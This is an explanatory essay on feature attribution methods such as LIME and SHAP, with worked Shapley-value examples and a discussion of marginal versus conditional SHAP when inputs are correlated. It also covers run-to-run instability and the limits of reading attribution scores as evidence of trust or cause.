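# Feature attribution as evidence about trust, mechanism and cause

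## What attribution methods are meant to deliver

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques that give each input to a model a numerical score for its part in a prediction. The inputs are called features, such as a patient's age or the presence of a word in an email. Researchers developed the techniques mainly for black-box models, whose output anyone can observe for any input but whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017.

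*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has the flu. LIME adds a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor compares the list with what they already know about flu and decides whether to accept the prediction.

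A reader of that list might draw any of three conclusions. The first is that the prediction can be trusted and is safe to act on, because a physician would give similar reasons. The second is that the list shows how the model gets from symptoms to a diagnosis or, in a much bigger step, how the illness behaves. The third is that the symptoms cause the illness, which is false here because the virus causes the sneezing. A pill that stopped the sneezing would probably lower the model's estimate without affecting the infection. A reader can't tell from the numbers which of these conclusions is justified.

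### The stated goals

Ribeiro and colleagues' main goal was trust, which they divided into two kinds. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A doctor might have the first kind of trust without the second, accepting a particular flu diagnosis but not wanting the model to run unsupervised in a children's ward.

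Developers usually judge a model by holding back part of their data and counting how often the model gets that part right. But the held-back cases come from the same collection as the training cases and share its defects. Ribeiro and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on data leakage, in which a patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training data and the held-back data. (This could happen if, say, a cancer clinic issued its own block of numbers.) A model that relies on the ID number will do very well on the held-back cases and fail at the next hospital. Reading the raw records will probably not expose the problem, but a score list with "patient ID" near the top makes it obvious. This assumes that the list is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model actually does, a condition Ribeiro and colleagues state themselves.

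LIME is a local method, meaning that it explains one prediction at a time. A global explanation would describe the model's behaviour over all its inputs. Good local explanations do not together provide a global one, because a feature can dominate one patient's prediction and hardly matter for the rest. To help users decide whether to trust the model as a whole, Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing them a selection of explained cases, chosen to cover the features that matter most often. This is a sensible compromise, though the selection can miss cases where the model goes wrong. They also wanted the method to be model-agnostic, needing only inputs and outputs, so that users can run it on any model and compare competing models on equal terms.

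To support explanations generally, they cite earlier findings that people accept movie recommendations more readily when given an explanation. This is weaker support than it looks, since an explanation that made people accept bad recommendations would have the same effect. A good method should sometimes make its user more suspicious. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, are more careful and speak of "appropriate user trust". Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a set of slides for American insurance regulators, likewise lists calibrating trust, rather than raising it, among the reasons for wanting an explanation.

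Lundberg and Lee also want explanations of a model's predictions to show how to improve the model and to help people understand "the process being modeled". That process is something outside the model, such as the flu or the way borrowers come to default. Most of their paper is about how to divide a prediction fairly among the features, and it gives no separate argument that a fair division helps people understand the process.

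Scientists have used interpretation methods to find out which features predict crop yields, personality traits and seasonal rainfall. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), who cite these studies in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that such researchers generally know they are describing a model, but often imply that their findings also hold outside it.

Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics. She fits a straight line to grades from Portuguese schools and gets a slope of 0.77, so each extra point in Portuguese (on a scale from 0 to 20) goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics. Then she trains a neural network on every feature she has, and the mean squared error on pupils outside the training set drops from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of the gain presumably comes from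 the extra features rather than the network. The slope described a relationship in the schools, but no single weight in the network does, since a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others. Attribution is one way to try to recover something like the slope from the network.

Attribution methods deliver something narrower than any of these goals. Writers in the field tend to use "interpretability", "explanation" and "attribution" interchangeably, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, distinguishes them. It defines interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. Explanation is a broad category that includes attribution, similar past cases and statements of what would have changed the outcome.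 Attribution only splits one prediction into one contribution per feature, and reaching any of the goals above requires a further inference from those contributions.

### The model, the data and the world

That inference can be about the model, the data used to train it, or the part of the world that the data came from, which Freiesleben and colleagues call the phenomenon.

In the leakage example, the sentence "the patient's ID number matters for the diagnosis" is true of the model, because its output changes with the number. It is also true of the data, because ID and diagnosis are associated there. It is false of the world, because ID numbers don't cause illness.

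A claim about a feature can also be true of the data but false of the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The claim "body mass index matters" is false of this model, which never receives it, but true of the data, because body mass index correlates with features the model does receive and so helps predict the model's output.

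Chen and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original SHAP paper, argue that what an attribution should explain depends on who is asking. An applicant whom a bank has turned down for a loan wants to know about the bank's model, even if it is a bad one, because that model made the decision. A biologist looking for the genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug wants to learn about the cancer. She has no particular interest in the model she trained, since many others might have fitted her measurements equally well.

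Freiesleben and colleagues describe the same divide as one between model audit and scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical and checks the model against standards or known facts, whereas a scientist who hopes to learn from the model has to trust it, at least provisionally. If an unexpected feature ranks highest, the auditor suspects a fault while the scientist suspects a discovery, and the scores don't show which is right. The doctor in the flu example can catch a bad model only because she already knows about flu, and a scientist looking for something new lacks that kind of knowledge. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that several rounds of auditing have to come before any scientific conclusions. That helps, but an audit can only catch faults that somebody knows how to look for.

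Sheh's slides show how easily these goals get mixed. His list of reasons for wanting explanations puts debugging, regulatory compliance and assigning blame next to having the model "teach us something new", and he asks his audience which of these purposes require true causality and which need only correlation. He limits himself to explaining the model, not real-world causes. On that view, an explanation that makes no sense in reality may still be a good explanation of a bad model, provided it reflects the model.

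### Correlation, confounding and intervention

Most readers of a list of attribution scores will eventually want to know what to change, and for that they need a few terms from the study of causes. Two variables correlate when they tend to vary together, so that knowing one helps in guessing the other. They can correlate because one causes the other or because both share a common cause, called a confounder.

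Coffee and lung cancer are a standard example. Narita, Saito and colleagues followed some 87,000 Japanese adults for an average of 17 years (*Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, 2018). After adjusting for age and region, they found that men who drank five or more cups a day developed lung cancer at 1.88 times the rate of men who drank none (this figure is called a hazard ratio, and 1 means no difference). But 76.9 per cent of those heavy coffee drinkers smoked, against 43.4 per cent of the men who drank no coffee. When Narita and colleagues also adjusted for smoking, which roughly means comparing men with similar smoking habits, the ratio fell to 1.14, with 1 well within the margin of error.

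A small diagram captures the usual reading. Write "smoking" at the top of a page, "coffee" at the bottom left and "lung cancer" at the bottom right. Draw one arrow from smoking down to coffee and another from smoking down to lung cancer, and draw nothing between coffee and lung cancer. The two lower items will correlate all the same, because both depend on the one above. (Perhaps smoking does not literally lead people to coffee and some shared disposition leads them to both. Comparing people with the same smoking habits still removes the misleading part.)

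The actual evidence is less clear-cut than the diagram. In the Japanese study, the association with one subtype, small-cell cancer, remained after the adjustment, though there were only nine cases among the heaviest coffee drinkers. In a large British cohort, Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Association of coffee and tea consumption with the risk of lung cancer*, found a drop similar to the one Narita and colleagues found. The ratio for four or more cups a day fell from 1.39 to 1.03 after adjustment for smoking and other factors. However, their table of participants lists 57 per cent as current smokers and 9 per cent as never having smoked. These labels are almost certainly swapped, so the result deserves some caution.

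Other pooled results suggest the opposite. Jabbari, Salari-Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and dose–response meta-analysis of prospective cohort studies*, combined 14 cohorts and got a relative risk of 1.28. The link was no weaker in the studies that adjusted for smoking than in those that did not. Zhu, Smith-Warner and colleagues (2020), in *Associations of coffee and tea consumption with lung cancer risk*, found a raised risk, 1.35, among coffee drinkers who had never smoked. They warn against reading it as causal because of residual confounding, which is confounding that remains after imperfect adjustment for a common cause. These results don't rule out a small effect of coffee itself, though smoking does seem to account for most of the raw association among the Japanese men.

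Suppose we train a model on those men's records but leave out smoking. Coffee will get a positive score for the heavy drinkers. The score is right about both the model and the data, but a man who gave up coffee because of it would probably gain very little. He needs to know the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value by outside action, written do(X = x), rather than observing that it has that value. Observing that a man drinks no coffee makes it more likely that he doesn't smoke, but taking away his coffee doesn't change whether he smokes. Setting the model's coffee field to zero is an intervention on the model's input, so it changes the prediction but not how much coffee the man drinks.

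Adjusting for more variables does not always help, because some of them may be colliders. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make those variables look related even when they are independent. Suppose that flu and broken legs are unrelated and that either can put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those without flu are then more likely to have a broken leg, since something must have brought them in. A model trained only on hospital records would learn that link and could use it to predict quite well, although the link does not exist in the general population.

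An attribution score reflects whatever mixture of causes, confounders and colliders produced the correlations in the training data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and these are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state and even more rarely satisfy. Freiesleben and colleagues report that the philosopher David Watson treated the conclusions of some of these methods as claims about causes in the world. They disagree, arguing that without additional assumptions, even methods that respect the correlations in the data reveal only associations.

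## How the scores are computed

LIME and SHAP both remove some of the inputs behind a prediction, run the model again and record how much the output changes. They differ in how they turn those changes into one number per feature. For both methods, someone first has to decide what "removing" an input means, because most models can't run with a value missing.

### LIME step by step

Suppose a model reads a product review and outputs the probability that the reviewer liked the product, and we want to explain its output for the review "slow start, great ending". LIME first splits the review into components that a person can understand, in this case its four words. Each component is either on or off, and in the original review all four are on. The model may instead work with long lists of numbers that represent words. For a photograph, the components are patches of similar neighbouring pixels,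 and switching a patch off means greying it out.

LIME then makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of components switched off, and runs the model on every copy. One copy might read "slow ending" and another just "great". Finally, LIME fits a linear function to the model's outputs. The function adds up one weight for each word present, and the scores are the weights that bring these totals as close as possible to the outputs. Copies that keep more of the original count for more in the fit, because the aim is to describe how the model behaves near this particular review.

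In symbols, write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original input, $z$ for an altered copy and $z'$ for the row of ones and zeros that records which of the copy's components are on. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the linear function $g$, with at most $K$ non-zero weights, that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

The squared term is the difference between the model and the linear function on one copy. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is the proximity weight, which equals 1 for a copy identical to $x$ and shrinks towards 0 as the distance $D$ grows, at a rate that depends on the kernel width $\sigma$. To stay within the limit of $K$ components, LIME first runs the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and then refits the weights of the $K$ remaining components by least squares. In the general version,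 $g$ can be some other simple model, such as a small decision tree, and a penalty for complexity replaces the fixed limit. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

The user chooses the components, the number of copies, the kernel width, the length of the list and what replaces a component that is turned off. The choice of components limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tone is everywhere. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear function will match it. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the copies and showing the user the result, which seems like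 a minimum precaution.

"Off" is harder to define for a table of numbers than for a text, since a patient always has some blood pressure. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the public software's default method. The software cuts each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. For every copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature, independently of the other features, and draws a value within that bin. A component such as blood pressure is on if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the patient's, and off if it falls in any of the other three.

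Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, in this version, the scores are proportional to the model's coefficients when the model is linear, and that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also show that the scores depend only on which bins the patient falls into, so two patients with almost the same blood pressure can get completely different explanations if a bin edge lies between them.

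Kernel width is the hardest setting to justify. When it is very large, proximity stops mattering, and a feature's score becomes the average output over copies in the patient's bin minus the average over copies outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg find that a score can cancel out to zero at certain smaller widths, so a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes tuning the width as especially difficult when there are many features.

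### Testing LIME on models with known answers

For most black boxes, nobody knows which features the model used, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough for them to check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on two collections of reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, and limited the models to ten features per prediction. For each of the 400 test reviews in a collection, they counted how many of the features the model had used appeared in LIME's list. On average, LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them for both kinds of model and both collections.

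Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a simpler procedure that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. The simpler procedure did substantially worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. This is decent evidence for LIME's practice of removing several components at once.

The test was fairly easy, though. LIME's lists also had ten entries, so they always had room for every feature the model used, and irrelevant entries did not lower the score. The score depended only on whether a feature appeared, not on the size or even the sign of its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the default that Garreau and von Luxburg report for tables. Any attribution method ought to score over 90 per cent on such models before anyone uses it on a neural network, but such a score doesn't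 show how well the method works on one.

### Variation from run to run

LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run on the same prediction can return different scores. *Green LIME* (2025) lists this as the most frequent criticism of the method.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs, using a random forest that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 copies per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features turned up consistently. In 20 runs on one case, the same two features always ranked first and second but often swapped places, so two runs agreed on the top feature only 61 per cent of the time.

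They got much worse results from a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. It takes 25 measurements at each of 24 time steps, or 600 inputs in total. For the two patients they examined, two runs gave the same top feature 37 and 31 per cent of the time. The overlap between two top-five lists (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both) averaged 0.26 and 0.18. This is perhaps unsurprising, since 1,000 copies is not many for estimating 600 weights.

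Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, although this can take impractically many when the kernel is narrow. *Green LIME* points out that many copies are wasted because they lie so far from the original that they get almost no weight. Zhou and colleagues propose a way to decide how many copies are enough. Each time their procedure adds a feature to the list, it tests whether the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up is larger than sampling noise would explain. If not, it draws more copies and starts again. With up to 100,000 copies allowed, all runs on the sepsis model agreed on the top feature, and the overlap between top-five lists rose to 1.0 for one patient and 0.78 for the other. The test needs more copies when the two candidates are closer, and it never separates features with exactly equal influence, for which a stable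 ranking would be misleading anyway.

Some models give steady results without any of this. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Over 50 runs, LIME kept selecting the same five features, including race and age. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports ten repeated runs per case on models of energy systems. The scores were very consistent for detecting faults but varied more for predicting energy use, particularly for buildings near the boundary between two building types. Rerunning LIME a few times takes little compute and shows whether the scores are stable. Fixing the random seed also makes the output repeat, but it hides any instability without removing it.

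Stable scores can still be the wrong ones for the user's purpose. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data with eight features. Three of them divided the cases into six groups, and within each group a different trio of features determined the label. They trained a forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. With the default settings LIME mostly picked the three features that separate the groups, and often missed the ones that mattered inside the group. When they drew the copies from a range one tenth as wide, for a case in one of the groups, LIME found the right trio. Neither list is exactly an error, because the grouping features really do matter if one looks at a wide enough neighbourhood. (The forest may also have learned the pattern imperfectly, so the true trio for the data need not be the true trio for the model.)

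The scores also depend on the value that stands in for a removed feature. *GLIME* (2023) compared LIME's lists of top features under different stand-ins and found an average overlap below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 altered copies of the input. Extra sampling doesn't fix this, because the scores measure something different under each stand-in.

### Shapley values

SHAP replaces LIME's adjustable fit with a formula from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the winnings. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all possible orders. In SHAP, the players are features and the winnings are the prediction.

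The formula needs a value function, $v(S)$, which gives the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are available. For $d$ features, with $N$ the set of all of them, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the amount that feature $i$ adds when it is combined with the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

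Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over inputs that share the feature values in $S$. When $S$ is empty, this is the average prediction. For other sets, they approximate $v(S)$ by filling in the missing features as if they were independent of those in $S$, which is safe only when they are independent.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Freiesleben and colleagues fitted a line that predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades, with a slope of 0.77. If the average Portuguese grade were 11, a pupil with a 15 would get a SHAP score of 0.77 × 4, or about 3.1 points in mathematics. A pupil with an 11 would get a score of zero, even though the model uses the Portuguese grade in the same way for every pupil.

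### One model and two references

A model with two inputs is small enough to do by hand. Let

$$f(a,b)=2a+b+2ab,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The last term is an interaction, a bonus of 2 that appears only when both inputs are 1. The four possible outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and their average is 2. We want to explain the case $a=b=1$, where the model returns 5.

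SHAP needs the value of each combination of inputs. If only $a=1$ is available, $b$ could be 0 or 1, so the output could be 2 or 5, with an average of 3.5. If only $b=1$ is available, the output could be 1 or 5, with an average of 3. The table compares these values with the ones we get by setting absent inputs to 0.

| Inputs available | Absent inputs averaged | Absent inputs set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
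| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Only $a$ | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only $b$ | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

In the averaged column, adding $a$ first raises the value from 2 to 3.5, a gain of 1.5. Adding it after $b$ raises the value from 3 to 5, a gain of 2. The SHAP score of $a$ is the average of these gains, 1.75. For $b$ the gains are 1 and 1.5, so its score is 1.25. The two scores sum to 3, which is the prediction of 5 minus the average prediction of 2.

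We can fit a linear function in the style of LIME to the column where absent means 0, counting all four cases equally. Because the cases are balanced, the weight for $a$ is the average output when $a$ is on minus the average when it is off, which is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The weight for $b$ is 3 − 1 = 2. The fitted function has a constant of −0.5 and returns 4.5 for the case we are explaining. This differs from the true output by 0.5 because a linear function can't reproduce the interaction between $a$ and $b$.

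So the same prediction by the same model yields 1.75 and 1.25, or 3 and 2, and the difference comes entirely from the reference. Shapley values and a linear fit both give 1.75 and 1.25 when computed from the averaged column, and both give 3 and 2 when computed from the zero column. The first pair accounts for the difference between the output of 5 and the typical output of 2, and the second for the difference between 5 and 0.

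LIME's proximity weights would change the result again. If the weights fell off so steeply that only copies with a single input removed still counted, the scores in the zero column would become 4 and 3, the drops in output from setting $a$ alone or $b$ alone to 0. They add up to 7, more than the whole prediction, because both drops include the bonus.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives an even starker example, in which a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0), because the first input then has the same value as in the reference. The survey computes this second result with another method, Integrated Gradients, but Shapley values give the same result.

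### Why this formula

Averaging over orders of arrival sounds fair but a little arbitrary. The main argument for it is that it is the only rule with these four properties:

- The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- A player who never changes the value of any combination gets zero.
- Two players who always add the same amount get the same score.
- If one game is the sum of two others, the scores are sums too.

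The zero column above shows why. We can split that game into three smaller ones. In the first, $a$ earns 2 and $b$ contributes nothing, so $b$ must get zero and $a$ the full 2. In the second, $b$ earns 1 and $a$ contributes nothing, so $b$ must get the full 1. In the third, the pair earns 2 if both are present and nothing otherwise. The players are interchangeable in this game, so they must split the 2 evenly. The totals must therefore be 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Shapley's proof works in the same way, since any game breaks down into pieces like these.

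Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. One of these is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

These guarantees apply to the game, meaning the function $v$, and the model enters only through $v$. Both columns of the table come from the same model and both pairs of scores satisfy all four properties, yet the scores differ. The rule is unique only after someone has chosen the value function. Even "a player who never changes the value" needs care, because when inputs are correlated, some value functions give credit to a feature that the model never reads. The sum property also has a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the model would respond to a change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work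 that found four different quantities called Shapley values in model explanation, and recommends that authors state which one they computed.

### Computing SHAP by regression

The exact formula needs $v$ for every combination of features. With 20 features there are just over a million combinations, and each value of $v$ is itself an average over many runs of the model. One can sample random orders of arrival instead. Lundberg and Lee found a more economical route that goes back to LIME's weighted linear fit. If one replaces LIME's proximity weight with

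$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present, and drops the limit on the length of the list, the fitted weights are exactly the Shapley values. This is Kernel SHAP. The expression is infinite when all features are present or none are, which forces the fitted function to match the prediction and the average exactly.

LIME's weights fall steadily as more components go missing. The Shapley weights are symmetric, high when few features are present or few are missing and low when about half are present. With ten features, a combination with only one feature present or only one missing counts 70 times as much as a combination with five present. These combinations show most clearly what a feature does on its own and what it adds to all the others.

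The weights did not affect the SHAP scores in the two-input example, but they can with three inputs. Suppose a model returns 1 if three inputs are all on and 0 otherwise, with "absent" meaning off. An equally weighted fit gives each input a score of 1/4, which leaves part of the prediction unexplained, while the Shapley weights give each input 1/3.

An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), compared the two weightings on decision trees. For a tree that used three of 100 features, the sizes of the scores changed noticeably. For a tree that used all ten of its features, some scores changed sign, so a feature that raised the prediction under one weighting lowered it under the other. Lundberg and Lee attributed this to the weights, but their LIME results came from its public software, whose other settings may also have differed.

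Kernel SHAP normally works from a sample of combinations of features, so its scores also vary from run to run. For decision trees, sampling is unnecessary because an algorithm called TreeSHAP can use their structure to compute exact values quickly.

### Scores for the whole model

So far, every score has belonged to a single prediction. To rank features across a whole dataset, a common approach is to compute SHAP scores for many cases and average their absolute values for each feature. In the example above, $a$ scores 1.75, 1.25, −1.75 and −1.25 over the four possible inputs, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 1.5. For $b$ it is 1. If the signs were kept, both averages would be zero, because SHAP measures departures from the average output. Without the signs, however, the ranking doesn't show whether a feature tends to raise or lower the output. Ribeiro and colleagues build a similar global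 score from LIME by adding up each feature's absolute weights over many cases and taking the square root.

Permutation importance is another global score. It measures how much accuracy the model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases in a dataset with known outcomes. Suppose the outcome in our example always equals $f(a,b)$, so the model starts with no error. Shuffling $a$ raises the mean squared error to 5 on average, and shuffling $b$ raises it to 2.5. Permutation importance therefore rates $a$ twice as high as $b$, while mean absolute SHAP rated it one and a half times as high.

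Mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance can differ by much more than that. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't use the true outcomes, so a feature that strongly affects the predictions without improving them will still rank high. Its permutation importance on fresh data would be near zero or negative. Permutation importance also depends on the dataset. If a model relies on leaked patient ID numbers, shuffling the ID column would greatly reduce accuracy on records from the original hospital, but not at a hospital where the numbers carry no information. A method called SAGE combines the two ideas by computing Shapley values for a game in which the payoff is the model's predictive performance.

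Shuffling a column also breaks its connection with every other column. This does no harm in the example, because $a$ and $b$ were already independent.

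## What correlated inputs do to the scores

Features in real data are rarely independent. For example, a patient's weight is a good predictor of their waist measurement. The value function can fill in a missing waist measurement using all the patients in the data or only those who weigh the same as the patient whose prediction is being explained.

Marginal SHAP, which much of the literature calls "interventional", fills in the unknown features with values drawn from all cases. Conditional SHAP, also called "observational", draws those values only from cases that match the known features. The two agree only when the features are independent. Choosing between them means choosing a value function, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

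### Credit for an unused input

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, whose output doesn't depend on $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. The scores are meant to explain the model's output at (1, 1), which is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the two scores must add up to the remaining 1/2.

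| Inputs known | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2=1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. Conditional SHAP averages over the cases where $x_2=1$, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of them. Marginal SHAP averages over all the data, where $x_1$ is 1 only half the time.

In the conditional column, whichever input is added first raises the value from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/4. In the marginal column, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ never adds anything, so $x_1$ scores 1/2 and $x_2$ scores 0.

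So conditional SHAP gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets no credit, because in the conditional game $x_2$ adds information about $x_1$.

Now consider two more models, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Like the original, they return 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so no test on real data could tell the three apart. Their scores at (1, 1) are:

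| Model | Marginal scores ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Conditional scores ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Only the marginal scores distinguish the three models. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show that two models that agree on all realistic inputs always get the same conditional scores. They count this as an advantage, but it can also be a serious drawback. Suppose $x_1$ is a symptom and $x_2$ is a leaked hospital code that happens to match it. At another hospital, where the code doesn't match the symptom, the first model will still work and the second will fail, even though their conditional scores were the same.

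### Which filling-in to use

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish a patient's true blood pressure from the number typed into the program. Changing one typed number needn't change the others, even if the true values correlate. We can therefore find the effect of setting some inputs by letting the rest vary as they usually do, and the result is the marginal value. The calculation requires no knowledge of what causes what among the patients.

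Janzing and colleagues think the marginal values, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation to the conditional values, are the right quantity. They therefore think that people who try to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional values more accurately make the scores worse.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features and warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they measure error against the conditional scores, which they take to be the true ones. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, whatever the correlations, and it is hard to see how that is wrong about the model. Those who favor conditional scores and those who favor marginal scores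 mostly disagree about what the scores should measure.

Frye and colleagues have a different objection, which applies even if the model is all one cares about. Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. In the example above it uses (1, 0) and (0, 1). Those do no harm when the model is simply $x_1$, but training places no limits on what a model does there. Take a fourth model,

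$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\,x_1(1-x_2).$$

It matches the other three on all real data, but it returns 11 for (1, 0). At (1, 1) its marginal scores are 3 for $x_1$ and −2.5 for $x_2$, so a prediction of 1 appears to result from two large opposing effects. The arithmetic is right, but the scores are this large because the model returns 11 at (1, 0), where there are no real cases.

Frye and colleagues measured the effect of correlated features on SHAP scores, using artificial data with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the remaining 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model to spot the outliers, which it did perfectly. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. With very little noise, a quarter of marginal SHAP's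 explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two thirds were. Conditional SHAP made far fewer mistakes.

This test suits conditional SHAP unusually well. A model that detects odd combinations of inputs responds to the odd combinations that marginal SHAP produces, as Frye and colleagues found from its outputs. They could also calculate the conditional distributions directly because they had written the data-generating formula, which nobody has for hospital records.

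Another experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 per cent of the data, but its marginal score for sex, aggregated over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional scores barely changed. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the new model no longer uses the sex field, as its marginal score correctly shows. I think both are right, because they are answering different questions. A model with a marginal score of zero for sex can still discriminate through other features that reveal a person's sex, and those features can keep the conditional score above zero even if the model doesn't use the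 sex field.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend marginal scores for questions about the model and conditional scores for questions about the data. This seems the most reasonable position, although one of their two supporting experiments is weak evidence for it. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score and reset the features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. But for a model that is linear in the log odds, as theirs was, the marginal score is defined as the change that this resetting produces, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better.

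In the other, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding together 40 of the genes and some noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score, because conditional scores give some credit to the dropped genes. However, an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, did about as well with marginal scores. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

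Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They too criticize marginal SHAP for using impossible inputs. If a dataset's third column is the product of the first two, nearly every filled-in row will break that rule.

They object that conditional SHAP scores depend on which columns happen to be in the table. In the earlier model $2a+b+2ab$, $a$ scored 1.75 and $b$ scored 1.25. If we add a column $c$ that is an exact copy of $b$, the predictions don't change, but the conditional scores become 1.83 for $a$ and 0.58 each for $b$ and $c$. The score for $a$ rises because $a$ contributes 2 when it is added after $b$'s information and only 1.5 when it is added before. With two columns carrying that information, $a$ comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders instead of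 half. Two auditors could therefore get different scores for the same model just because one of them kept a redundant column. If the model ignores $c$, marginal SHAP gives it zero and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

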